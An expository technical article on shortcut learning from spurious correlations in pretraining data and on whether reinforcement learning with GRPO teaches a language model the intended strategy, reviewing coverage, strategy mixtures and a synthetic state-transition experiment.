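# Spurious correlations in pretraining data and whether reinforcement learning teaches a model the intended solution strategy

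## Background: pretraining, reinforcement learning and shortcuts

A language model can learn both the intended method for solving a kind of problem and a shortcut, which relies on something in the training text that happened to accompany the answer but has nothing to do with why the answer is correct. Developers often then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts new problems and is rewarded for right answers. After this, the model might use the intended method more often, use it no more often but make fewer mistakes in carrying it out, or learn a method it did not have before. Test scores can rise in all three cases, so you can't tell from a higher score alone which one happened.

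### Pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining runs the model over a very large body of text and, at each position, adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by reducing the loss, −ln p, averaged over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. The loss at a position is 0.69 if the model gave the true token a probability of 50%, and 3.0 if it gave it 5%.

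That formula does not include how the model arrives at its predictions. If the text contains exercises followed by their answers, the model can lower its loss by working the answers out. It can also do so by using any feature of the earlier text that correlates with the answer, such as the layout of the exercise or a recurring phrase. If that feature predicts the answer well enough, the loss falls just as far.

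### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes complete answers, a program checks each one, and training makes the answers that passed more likely. For mathematics, the program might compare the final number with a known solution; for code, it might run tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, credits the term RLVR to Lambert and colleagues and contrasts the method with the older practice of having people, or a model trained on people's preferences, score the answers.

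The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This is less noisy than human opinion, but in most mathematical setups the program checks only the final answer, so a model that got the right number from an irrelevant hint gets the same reward as one that worked it out.

Much RLVR training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the model samples a group of G answers, and the checker returns their rewards. GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

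A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The update makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If two of eight answers to one problem are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero, but training pushes each correct answer up more strongly than it pushes each wrong one down. The rarer result always gets the larger push, so if six of the eight answers were correct, each correct answer would get +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

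Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. The update therefore makes every token in a wrong answer less likely, including those in correct steps, and every token in a right answer more likely, including those in irrelevant remarks. Over many samples, much of this evens out, because a remark that appears equally often in right and wrong answers is made more likely by some updates and less likely by others. A step becomes more likely overall when it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones, whatever the reason.

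GRPO also caps how much a single update can change a token's probability, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that, without the cap and the penalty and with rewards of 1 and 0, the update from one problem points from the average wrong answer towards the average right one, with its size scaled by σ. With eight answers, σ is largest when four are correct, at 0.5. It is 0.43 when two are correct and 0.33 when one is.

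If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean (1 or 0), so the numerator of each answer's advantage is zero. σ is also zero, but in practice the advantage counts as zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

Groups often give no signal because their answers are all right or all wrong. A model that solves a problem with probability p produces such a group of G answers with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, that is under 1% for a problem the model solves half the time and about 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates from 64 attempts each by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal at a group size of eight, and 17% still would at a group size of 64. For 11.2% of the problems,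 Llama's 64 attempts had all succeeded or all failed. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) draws extra problems and discards those the model got entirely right or entirely wrong. This avoids wasted updates but doesn't help with problems the model never solves, because GRPO has nothing to reinforce on a problem until an attempt succeeds.

### Temperature, pass@k and coverage

Once the model has computed probabilities for the next token, the software usually picks the token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the sampling temperature, T, makes the distribution sharper or flatter. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, these become 94% and 6% at T = 0.5, and 67% and 33% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of picking the most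 likely token approaches 100%.

Whether random sampling hurts accuracy depends on how hard the problem is. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (Qin, Park and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 answers from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 high-school mathematics problems, at each of several temperatures up to 1.2. Before any reinforcement learning, higher temperatures made the model less accurate on easy problems and slightly more successful on hard ones. Higher temperatures make the model depart from its most probable approach more often, which would explain this if that approach is usually right on easy problems and usually wrong on hard ones.

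The usual score for a model is pass@1, the proportion of problems it solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the proportion it solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves a given problem with probability p per attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, the probability of at least one success in 64 attempts is 96%. So the two scores can differ widely, and pass@1 can rise a great deal on problems the model could already solve given enough attempts.

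Coverage measures what a model can solve at all. It is pass@k for a large k, at whichever temperature suits the model best. Qin and colleagues used k = 64. They used each model's own best temperature because reinforcement learning changes how a model reacts to temperature, and a comparison at one fixed temperature would mix that change with a change in what the model can solve. *DeepSeekMath* had already reported a similar comparison at a fixed temperature of 0.7. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a majority vote over several answers but did not raise pass@k, as one would expect if training had mainly shifted probability towards right answers the model could already produce.

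Coverage has its own weaknesses. The number of solved problems grows roughly with the logarithm of k, the number of attempts, so a coverage figure applies only to a particular k. Coverage also includes problems solved by lucky guesses. A model that guesses an answer correctly one time in ten will almost certainly get it right at least once in 64 attempts, even without a sound method. Two models with the same coverage may also solve different problems.

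### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A score also depends on where the test problems come from. Training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when the same process generates all of them and no example influences which others appear. Researchers usually approximate this by splitting one dataset at random.

Suppose a classifier must tell code from prose, and all the code in its data is in Spanish while all the prose is in English. Language is irrelevant to the task, but it predicts the label perfectly in these data. This is an example of a spurious correlation, a statistical link between a feature and the answer that holds in some data but is not part of what makes the answer correct. The irrelevant feature, here the language, is called the cue. A shortcut is a strategy that uses the cue to get the answer or a step towards it. The intended strategy is the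 one the designers want, here checking whether the passage contains code, and it works wherever the task is well posed.

| Passage | In the training data? | Intended strategy | Shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish code | yes | code | code |
| English prose | yes | prose | prose |
| Spanish prose | no | prose | code |
| English code | no | code | prose |

Both strategies score 100% on an i.i.d. test set, because it contains only the kinds of passage in the top two rows. Their results differ only on the kinds in the bottom two rows. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave this behaviour its current name, though researchers had long known versions of it as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect.

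In experiments, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model, learned to classify text by its language instead of by whether it was code or prose. After fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) on Spanish code and English prose, the model classified Spanish prose as code and English code as prose.

The experimenters ran the same kind of contest between 37 features of text, in 663 pairs. For each pair, they trained the model on passages in which the two features always went together, then tested it on passages in which they conflicted and measured how strongly its answers favoured one feature over the other. Most of the results can be explained by a single number for each feature, called its feature strength. The difference between two strengths predicts the outcome, much as the difference between two chess ratings predicts a game. When the experimenters estimated each pair's strengths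 from all the other pairs, they predicted the winner correctly for 92.4% of pairs.

Language and leetspeak (spelling that replaces letters with digits) are among the strongest features, and both run through an entire passage. Lying, harmful advice and flattery of the user's mistaken beliefs are among the weakest, and a feature's strength does not depend on how much the designers care about it. In one contest, the training data contrasted emotional falsehoods with unemotional truths. The model then sorted by emotion, grouping an unemotional passage with the truths even though every sentence in it was absurdly false.

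Adding examples in which the two features conflict can lead a model to learn the intended strategy. When the experimenters added passages that broke the correlation and labelled them by the weaker feature, the effect depended on the number of such passages rather than their fraction of the data. Adding a whole third row of the table, such as English code with the label "code", led the model to handle the remaining row correctly in 69% of cases. The model failed systematically where the cue was much stronger than the intended feature. Naming the intended feature in the prompt during fine-tuning also helped in most cases where the model had otherwise favoured the cue. When the two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of training runs produced a model that used neither and gave nearly every passage the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the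 model used.

These experiments used classifiers that learn from labels, and the experimenters left reinforcement learning for later work. An AI system carried out most of the runs, nobody reviewed the code in detail, and the researcher in charge is about 80% confident that the overall story is correct. The ranking of features was fairly consistent across other models and training methods, though, which is some reason to trust it.

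Such links also arise in models that follow free-form instructions. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* identifies cases in which language models learned to associate a sentence's grammatical pattern with a subject area, sometimes so strongly that the pattern overrode the meaning of the prompt. However, a model that samples its answers does not have to rely on a single strategy. Qin and colleagues planted a cue in a synthetic task and concluded that their pretrained model had learned both the intended strategy and the shortcut.

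## How one model can hold a correct strategy and a shortcut at once

After pretraining, the model in that experiment solved about 40% of new problems. A model that always used the intended strategy but made mistakes on 60% of the problems would have got the same score. So saying that a model holds two strategies has to mean more than saying it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

### Defining a mixture

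Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, describe each answer as the result of two choices. Given a problem x, the model picks a strategy z with probability r(z|x), then writes an answer y with probability g(y|x, z). The overall probability of an answer is the sum over strategies:

p(y|x) = Σ r(z|x) · g(y|x, z)

The term r(z|x) is the strategy's share on that problem. If the model has only an intended strategy and a shortcut, its chance of a right answer is

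P(right) = s·a + (1 − s)·b

where s is the share of the intended strategy, a is its execution reliability (how often it gives the right answer when the model uses it) and b is the shortcut's. With s = 42%, a = 95% and b = 0, the model gets 40% of answers right. It also gets 40% with s = 100% and a = 40%, but then there is no mixture.

The formula doesn't determine which strategies a model has, because many different ways of splitting the model into strategies produce the same outputs. In the extreme case, every "strategy" is a copy of the whole model, so the choice between them changes nothing. Altabaa and Lafferty therefore also require a strategy to mean the same thing from one problem to the next. A shortcut can easily meet this requirement, because anyone can apply a rule like "give the answer the cue points to" to a new problem and compare the result with what the model does.

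### Where the switching happens

The only randomness in an attempt comes from sampling tokens, so two attempts at the same problem are identical until they sample different tokens. If the token sampled there commits the model to a strategy, the rest of the attempt tends to follow that strategy. Altabaa and Lafferty expected such branch points to be among the tokens that are hard for the model to predict. Their method for recovering strategies did worse when they focused it on the easy tokens.

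A model can also use one strategy on some problems and the other on the rest, or choose afresh at each step of a solution. These forms leave different traces in the results. Suppose the intended strategy has an average share of 50% and never fails, the shortcut is always wrong, and each problem has two steps that must both be right:

| The model switches between | Right in one attempt | Right at least once in ten | Solutions with one right and one wrong step |
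| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| problems | 50% | 50% | none |
| attempts at one problem | 50% | 99.9% | none |
| steps of one solution | 25% | 94% | 50% |

Pass@1 is the same in the top two rows, but extra attempts at a problem help only if the model sometimes uses the intended strategy on it.

Both strategies can also contribute to the prediction of a single token. Inside the network, signals often add up as scores before the last step turns them into probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers. The intended rule adds 2 to the score of the right one, and the cue adds 3 to whichever answer it points to. If the cue points to the right answer, that answer leads by 5 and gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) = 99.3%. If the cue points to the wrong answer, the right one trails by 1 and gets 27%. When the cue points to the right answer, the rule alone would give that answer 88% and the cue alone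 95%, so no weighted average of the two could reach 99.3%. Neither strategy therefore has a share in the strict sense of a weight in an average, though researchers can still measure how much each signal affects the prediction.

A low sampling temperature can hide the fact that a model has learned both the correct strategy and a shortcut. If the model gives one strategy's answer a 60% probability and the other's 40%, sampling at a temperature near zero almost always produces the first answer, so the model appears to have only one strategy.

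### Slips, memorized answers and superposition

A model that follows a shortcut makes errors that match the cue, whereas mistakes in carrying out the intended strategy can produce any wrong answer. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses this difference to measure shortcuts in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. During training, each task came with its own irrelevant visual cue, and the test pairs each task with a cue from another. The shortcut rate is the percentage of test trials in which the robot attempts the cue's task instead of the one in the instruction. Trials that are neither successes nor shortcuts count as plain failures.

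A memorized answer helps only with the problem it belongs to, whereas a shortcut works on any new problem in which the cue still predicts the answer. Testing on new problems therefore rules out simple recall but not shortcuts.

Qin and colleagues called their model's state a "superposition" of strategies. Interpretability researchers use that word differently, to mean that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their representations overlap. Both can occur in one network. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 64 dimensions to label 12,800 classes of handwritten characters. They suspect that it stored the links between characters and labels in superposition. Those links all served one strategy, and for part of training the network also had another.

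### Why training leaves the shortcut in place

A model may keep a shortcut even when it has a rule that is always right, because whether a network uses a feature depends only partly on how well the feature predicts the answer. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate this from availability, meaning how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. They generated data with two features, one that predicted the label 90% of the time and another that was less accurate but which they made larger in the input. When the size difference was large enough, networks relied on the less accurate feature. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more of it.

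In that experiment neither feature was perfect, so it was reasonable for the model to make some use of both. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear model one input feature that always equalled the label (+1 or −1). A second feature, the cue, matched the label in 90% of training examples and was ten times as large. The other 298 features were noise. They trained the model on 1,000 examples until it classified all of them correctly. On test data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time, accuracy fell below 40%. Accuracy was about 90% on the examples where the cue was right and about 30% where it was wrong.

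This happens because the loss, −ln p, never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing for more confidence on examples that the model already gets right. For a linear model, this leads towards the smallest weights that classify every example with a fixed margin. Because the cue is ten times as large as the perfect feature, a weight of 0.1 on the cue has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the feature. That leaves about 100 exceptions, which the model can fit using the noise. Using the cue and the noise together requires smaller weights than relying mainly on the perfect feature. Puli and colleagues reduced shortcut learning on several image and language tasks by using losses that discourage excess confidence, which suggests that the shortcut learning was caused partly by the training objective as well as by the data.

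Another reason is that a model that already predicts well from the cue has little error left to learn from. If the model gives the right answer probability p, the gradient on that answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, so when the cue raises p from 50% to 95%, the gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this gradient starvation. In one of its experiments, a network learned to tell cats from dogs by the brightness of altered photographs, even though whiskers and all the other usual features were still visible. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a slight shift of the training points made one feature sufficient to separate two classes, and a network with 500 hidden units then ignored the other feature, which it had used before the shift.

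Gradient starvation alone would leave the model with only the shortcut, but it can still learn the rule from examples where the shortcut fails. Suppose the cue is right 90% of the time and the model gives the cue's answer a probability of 90%. The loss is 0.11 on examples where the cue is right and 2.3 where it is wrong. The average is 0.33, and about 70% of it comes from the 10% of examples where the cue is wrong. Learning the rule would reduce that loss, while the other examples do little to discourage the shortcut.

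The order of training matters too. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), image models trained early on images whose texture strongly predicted the label scored well when the texture matched the label but often failed when the two conflicted. Making the texture less predictive early in training helped, but later fine-tuning on images rich in that texture could quickly undo this.

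### A changing blend of four algorithms

The clearest measurements of a blend come from small models trained on artificial sequences. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They drew between 4 and 2,048 random chains of ten states each, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next state in sequences from these chains. The model has to work out how the chain behaves from the sequence itself, with no change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning.

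The task has four candidate algorithms, which differ in what they count and how they use the counts. An algorithm can count single states (unigrams) or pairs of neighbouring states (bigrams). It can then predict directly from those counts, called inference, or use them to work out which training chains fit best and predict from those chains' memorized probabilities, called retrieval. Bigram inference works on any chain, while bigram retrieval is more accurate on the training chains and worse on new ones.

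To find the blend, they looked for four weights that brought the weighted average of the algorithms' predictions as close as possible to the model's own. Formally, the weights w minimise the average of

[p_model − Σ w·p_algorithm]²

subject to being non-negative and adding up to 1. The fit was almost perfect in every setting. With 64 training chains, the model moved from unigram inference to bigram inference, and after about 1,000 training steps bigram retrieval slowly took over.

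Park and colleagues fitted the weights of the four predictors only on sequences from the training chains, then used them to predict how the model would do on new chains. They correctly predicted that its performance there would first improve and then get worse, which suggests that the close fit was not just a result of having four adjustable predictors. In another run, the training loss fell smoothly while the blend of predictors changed, so the loss curve would not have revealed the switch.

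In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) later traced a separate circuit for each of the four algorithms in networks trained on the same task. They did this by cutting one internal connection at a time, replacing its signal with an average. Whether a network memorized or generalized depended on which circuit formed faster and, with more chains, on whether the network had the capacity to store them all.

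Retrieval is not a shortcut in the strict sense, because it uses no irrelevant cue. It resembles one in that it pays off only while new data look like the training data. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such blends as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts and how complicated it is. The weight on the more complicated strategy is 1/(1 + e^−η), with

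η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔC

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the more complex strategy's loss is, ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity, and α and γ are constants fitted to the model. Early in training, the penalty dominates and the simpler strategy gets most of the weight. The evidence term then grows, but more slowly than N, so halving ΔL more than doubles the training needed for the two strategies to get equal weight. With three fitted constants, the account closely reproduced the predictions of the researchers' transformers in three kinds of task.

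The complicated strategy in those tasks was memorizing, whereas with a planted cue it would usually be the intended strategy. If the same trade-off applies, a cue that rarely fails makes ΔL small, and the shortcut would keep a large weight through a lot of training. Nobody has shown this for cues in language models, and Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their account only to the kinds of sequences seen in training.

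### Two sorting algorithms in separate models

A task can have two solutions without one model containing both. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different numbers, and all of them reached perfect accuracy. When the researchers disabled the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly, while the others got almost no lists right. Only the models that needed both layers could sort lists much longer than 16 numbers.

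The random starting values of the weights determined which algorithm a model learned. With both layers initialised at the same scale (0.010), 26% of 100 models used both attention layers. All models did when only the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, and none did when only the first layer's scale was raised to 0.012, plausibly because the layer with larger starting weights gets larger updates and solves the task before the other becomes useful. Nearly all models used one layer when the numbers ran up to 64, but most used two when the task was made harder with numbers up to 512. Increasing the network's capacity by making it wider favoured one layer.

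The one-layer algorithm failed on lists of consecutive integers, even short ones. Numbers this close together are rare when the model sorts 16 numbers from a wide range, so the failure had almost no effect on training performance. They become common in longer lists drawn from the same range. However, the extra layer does not always help with longer lists. When the task was to find the smallest number in a list, the one-layer models did better on longer lists.

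A one-layer sorting model's algorithm is fixed by the end of training, and sampling more answers from it will not bring out the other algorithm. An average over many training runs could look like a mixture of strategies even if each model used only one.

### "Unit" or "block"

Qin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solve a problem many times and arranged the solutions as a tree that branches wherever the texts diverge. For each branch, they recorded how often its solutions reached the right answer. On one MATH-500 problem, success depended heavily on whether the model had written "unit" or "block", although the choice made no difference to the mathematics. They inspected trees for 30 problems and saw similar effects of phrasing and formatting.

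This is better evidence than an ordinary correlation. The text before the branch is the same, so the model's state is too, and the sampler picks the next word at random. If the solutions first diverge at that word, the word causes the gap in accuracy after it, apart from sampling noise. That noise can be considerable because the published trees use only 64 samples per problem. If 16 of them pass through a branch with 50% accuracy, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points.

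The tree does not show why the word matters. Qin and colleagues attribute the effect to superficial patterns in the training data, but they did not trace it to a specific one. It is also unclear whether the model is using a shortcut in the strict sense. When the solution contains the word that leads to more wrong answers, the model may base a step on the word itself, or it may continue with the intended strategy and make more mistakes. Only the first case would be a mixture of strategies, because in the second the model would use a single strategy whose reliability depends on wording.

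### Testing for a mixture

The most direct test for a shortcut is to change the cue and leave the problem alone. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) did this with AI agents that could call a search engine or run code. During training, an irrelevant tag appeared on factual questions, for which searching is useful. Adding the tag to mathematics problems then raised needless searches by 19.9 points on one problem set and 39.2 on another. Since only the tag changed, it caused the increase. The reverse experiment, with code-related tags on the mathematics problems in training, produced almost no needless use of code on one set of factual questions and a small rise on another. Similar-looking cues can therefore differ greatly in their effect, and a null result rules out a shortcut only for the cue tested. A positive result doesn't show that the model also has the intended strategy.

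To tell the two strategies apart, researchers need problems on which the strategies give different answers. Singh and colleagues had such a test for their character-labelling network. Each prompt showed two labelled characters and then a third to label, which belonged to the same class as one of the two. The network could copy the label from the matching character, or it could recall the character's usual label from training and pick that one out of the prompt. Swapping the two labels made these strategies give opposite answers, so a score of 100% meant pure copying and 0% meant pure recall. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and during that time the score fell from indicating mostly copying to indicating mostly recall.

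A score of 50% on such a test shows that both strategies influence the output, provided that slips and guesses can't account for it. The score alone doesn't show whether the model alternates between them on every problem or copies on half the problems and recalls on the other half, but sampling each problem many times would. Problems on which the strategies conflict are also unusual by design, and a model might use the strategies in different proportions on ordinary ones.

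Researchers can examine single steps more closely by reading a model's written solutions. This works best when the strategies look different on the page, as in models trained on both forward and backward reasoning. In ordinary mathematics, the text can mislead. In one solution that Qin and colleagues collected, the model had to find the last nonzero digit of 137/500 = 0.274. It wrote that the digits after the decimal point were 74 and that only the 7 was nonzero, then correctly answered 4. In another, it calculated three people's earnings as $39.72, $38.53 and $39.59, but named the third person as the highest earner. The written steps do not support the answer in either case, so something else must have influenced it.

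Researchers can examine a model's internal states instead of relying on what it writes. Altabaa and Lafferty trained linear classifiers on the internal states of models that had learned several procedures for tasks such as sorting and addition. The classifiers could often identify which procedure a solution was following, especially at the points where the procedures differ. This shows that the internal states contain information about the procedure, but not that the model uses it. Disabling a component gives causal evidence, and in the sorting models the result was close to all or nothing.

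In most networks, the two strategies will not be so easy to separate. In the character-labelling network, copying and recall shared the second layer, and the switch between them happened in the first. Disabling the second layer would have damaged both strategies and revealed little about either. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts in image models were spread over the whole network. Early layers mostly added information about the cue, and later layers mostly lost information about the intended feature, so removing any single part would not have removed the shortcut.

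## The synthetic experiment that poses the question

Two strategies are easier to tell apart when the experimenters wrote the training data and know what each feature predicts. Qin and colleagues had found on MATH-500 that reinforcement learning made a model's answers more consistent but hardly changed its coverage. They then designed a synthetic task to reproduce this pattern in a setting simple enough to analyze. A small model learns two tables of numbers and applies them several times in a row, with no language or arithmetic involved.

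### A problem worked by hand

Each problem starts in a numbered state, and a series of actions moves it from one state to the next. The solver has to write out the whole chain of actions and states. The prompt gives the starting state but leaves out the actions. Instead it includes a second chain of "problem states", which the same actions produce under a different transition table. The solver has to work out the actions from this second chain, much as the reader of a word problem has to work out which calculations to make.

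The version below has four states, four problem states and four actions, while the real task has 20 of each. Each entry is the number the action leads to.

| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From state 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| From state 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| From state 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| From state 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| From problem state 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
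| From problem state 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| From problem state 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| From problem state 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A prompt might read "S2 P1 C1 P3 C0 P2 C2 P3 I3 I0", where S marks the starting state, P a problem state, C a context token and I an irrelevant token.

The first move is from problem state 1 to problem state 3. In the row for problem state 1, the 3 is under action 2, so the first action must be 2. In the upper half of the table, action 2 leads from state 2 to state 0. The next move, from problem state 3 to 2, can only be action 1, which leads from state 0 to state 1. The last move, from problem state 2 to 3, is action 3, which leads from state 1 back to state 0. The full solution is "S2 A2 S0 A1 S1 A3 S0", where A marks an action.

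This works for every problem because each row in the lower half contains each number exactly once, so only one action can connect two neighbouring problem states. The entries in the upper half are random, and from state 0, actions 1 and 2 both lead to state 1. A solver who wrongly chose action 2 would therefore still arrive at the right state.

The context tokens offer another way to predict the actions. Each action comes with a context token, and in the pretraining data each action appears more often with some contexts than with others. Suppose action 2 usually appears with context 1. A solver who sees C1 in the prompt can then guess that the first action is 2, which happens to be correct. But context 1 sometimes appears with other actions too, so it is an unreliable guide to the action, which the two problem states determine exactly. A solver who knows both tables gains nothing from the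 contexts. The contexts are the cue, and choosing actions by them is the shortcut.

The tokens at the end are random numbers unrelated to the actions. Qin and colleagues included them so that the model could also solve problems by memorization. The real prompts have ten such tokens, which allow about ten trillion combinations, so almost every problem has a unique sequence of them.

### Skewed data for pretraining, uniform data afterwards

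A real problem has five to ten actions. Qin and colleagues generated 200,000 problems with solutions for pretraining, 128 for reinforcement learning and 512 for evaluation. All three sets use the same two tables but differ in how often each action and each context appears.

In the pretraining set, both the contexts paired with each action and the actions taken from each state are skewed. The researchers drew 20 random probabilities for the contexts that accompany each action, and another 20 for the actions taken from each state. They drew both sets from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of probabilities that add up to one. Its concentration parameter, α, sets how even the lists are. A large α makes all 20 probabilities nearly equal, but with the α = 0.3 used here, a few of them take up most of the total.

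The strength of the skew can be measured by drawing two contexts for the same action and asking how often they match. For a list of K probabilities, the expected chance of a match is

(α + 1) / (Kα + 1)

With K = 20 and α = 0.3, this is 1.3/7, or about 0.19. If all contexts were equally likely, it would be 0.05. The skew is about the same as if each action used only five or six of the 20 contexts, equally often. Guessing the most likely action from the context alone would be right roughly 30% of the time, compared with 5% for a blind guess.

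The pretraining data contain a second spurious correlation. The same numbers apply to the actions taken from a given state, so the current state also predicts the next action, although it has nothing to do with which action is correct.

The reinforcement learning and evaluation sets are decorrelated, meaning that every action is equally likely from every state and every context is equally likely with every action. A model that chose actions by their contexts would now be right one time in 20 and would almost never get five or more right in a row.

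Qin and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with about a million parameters from scratch, going through the pretraining set once. The settings they list suggest that the loss covered the prompts as well as the solutions. If so, the model could lower its loss by learning the link between contexts and actions, even if it never used that link when writing solutions. Each context comes just before the next problem state in the prompt, and that state is easier to predict given the action the context suggests. Finding the link inside the network would therefore not be enough to show that the model uses the shortcut.

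The reinforcement learning stage used GRPO, with eight answers sampled per problem at a temperature of 1. In 100 passes through the 128 problems, the model attempted each one about 800 times.

### Results

After pretraining, the model solved about 40% of the problems in each set, reinforcement learning and evaluation, in a single attempt. It had not yet trained on either set, and both came from the same process, so any difference between the two solve rates was due to chance.

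Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on both the training and evaluation problems, but it rose more on the 128 training problems, which left a generalization gap. The model had seen each training problem 100 times, so it may have memorized some solutions. The evaluation problems are new only in a narrow sense, since solving them requires the same two tables.

Most of the improvement on the evaluation set appeared at temperatures above 0.5, where the model's answers became more consistent. Long solutions are sensitive to random sampling. In a ten-action solution, the model must work out 20 numbers (ten actions and the ten states they lead to), and if it samples each one correctly 99% of the time, the whole solution is right only 82% of the time. A small rise in the probability of each correct number therefore raises the score substantially.

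This result could mean that the model just became more careful, or that it shifted away from the shortcut. At low temperatures, the model already rarely takes a shortcut that is less probable than the right action. If training makes the shortcut even less probable, accuracy improves at high temperatures and hardly changes at low ones, just as it would if the model had stopped making random mistakes.

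Coverage, measured here with 128 attempts, rose only slightly. Qin and colleagues caution that coverage is easier to raise by brute force in such a small task than in real mathematics. With 20 states, a model that has not learned where an action leads can guess right one time in 20. If a problem contains one such gap and the model gets everything else right, the probability that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds is 99.9%. With two gaps, it is 27%. Each lucky guess during training also earns a reward, so GRPO can teach the model where the action leads.

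### Three changes that raised coverage more

Qin and colleagues then varied the task to see when reinforcement learning would add more to coverage. They found three changes that did so.

They first removed the misleading contexts from the data, and the gain in coverage grew. This is their most direct evidence that the contexts matter, but it doesn't show why. The model may have been following the contexts, or the extra numbers in the prompt, up to ten of them, may have made the tables harder to learn or apply. Keeping the contexts but making them uniform from the start of pretraining would remove only the spurious correlation.

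Another variation reduced the number of possible actions. Coverage again rose more, and so did accuracy at temperature zero. Unlike in the original task, the effect appeared mainly at low temperatures. Since random slips disappear at low temperatures, the model must have changed some of its most probable answers.

The third change, using four times as many problems for reinforcement learning, greatly increased the gain in coverage. Qin and colleagues contrast this with reports that very little data is enough to get most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. Even with the extra data, coverage did not reach 100%, and they leave the reason as an open question.

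The last two changes may have helped because they made each entry in the table of states come up more often. With 20 states and 20 actions, the table has 400 entries. The 128 problems contain about 960 actions, so each entry comes up 2.4 times on average, and about 9% never come up. With 512 problems, each comes up nearly ten times on average, and practically none are missing. Halving the number of actions would halve the table, so each entry would come up twice as often in the same 128 problems. If the model lacks some entries after pretraining, both changes give it more chances to guess them in a problem where it gets everything else right. The changes could then help for reasons unrelated to the contexts.

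### Other ways to score 40%

Qin and colleagues based their conclusion about a "superposition" on the pretraining results. The model had, in their words, memorized the whole training set, but it solved only about 40% of the new problems. A model that often relied on the contexts would do well in pretraining and badly on new problems, where the contexts are random, but so would other kinds of model.

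Pretraining is unlikely to have produced a mixture in which the model sometimes solves an entire problem from the contexts. Even in the pretraining data, a context reveals the action only about 30% of the time, so contexts alone would solve about one five-action problem in 400. If the contexts influence the model, they more plausibly do so one action at a time, by making some actions more likely than they would be given the problem states alone.

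Mistakes in carrying out the intended strategy could also explain the score. If the model handles each action correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets t actions right in a row with probability p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show how small differences in accuracy compound over long tasks. Problems here have 7.5 actions on average, so an accuracy of about 88% per action would produce a score of 40%. Each action takes two lookups, one in each table, so this corresponds to about 94% per lookup. Raising the accuracy per action from 88% to 95% would bring the score to almost 70% without any change of strategy.

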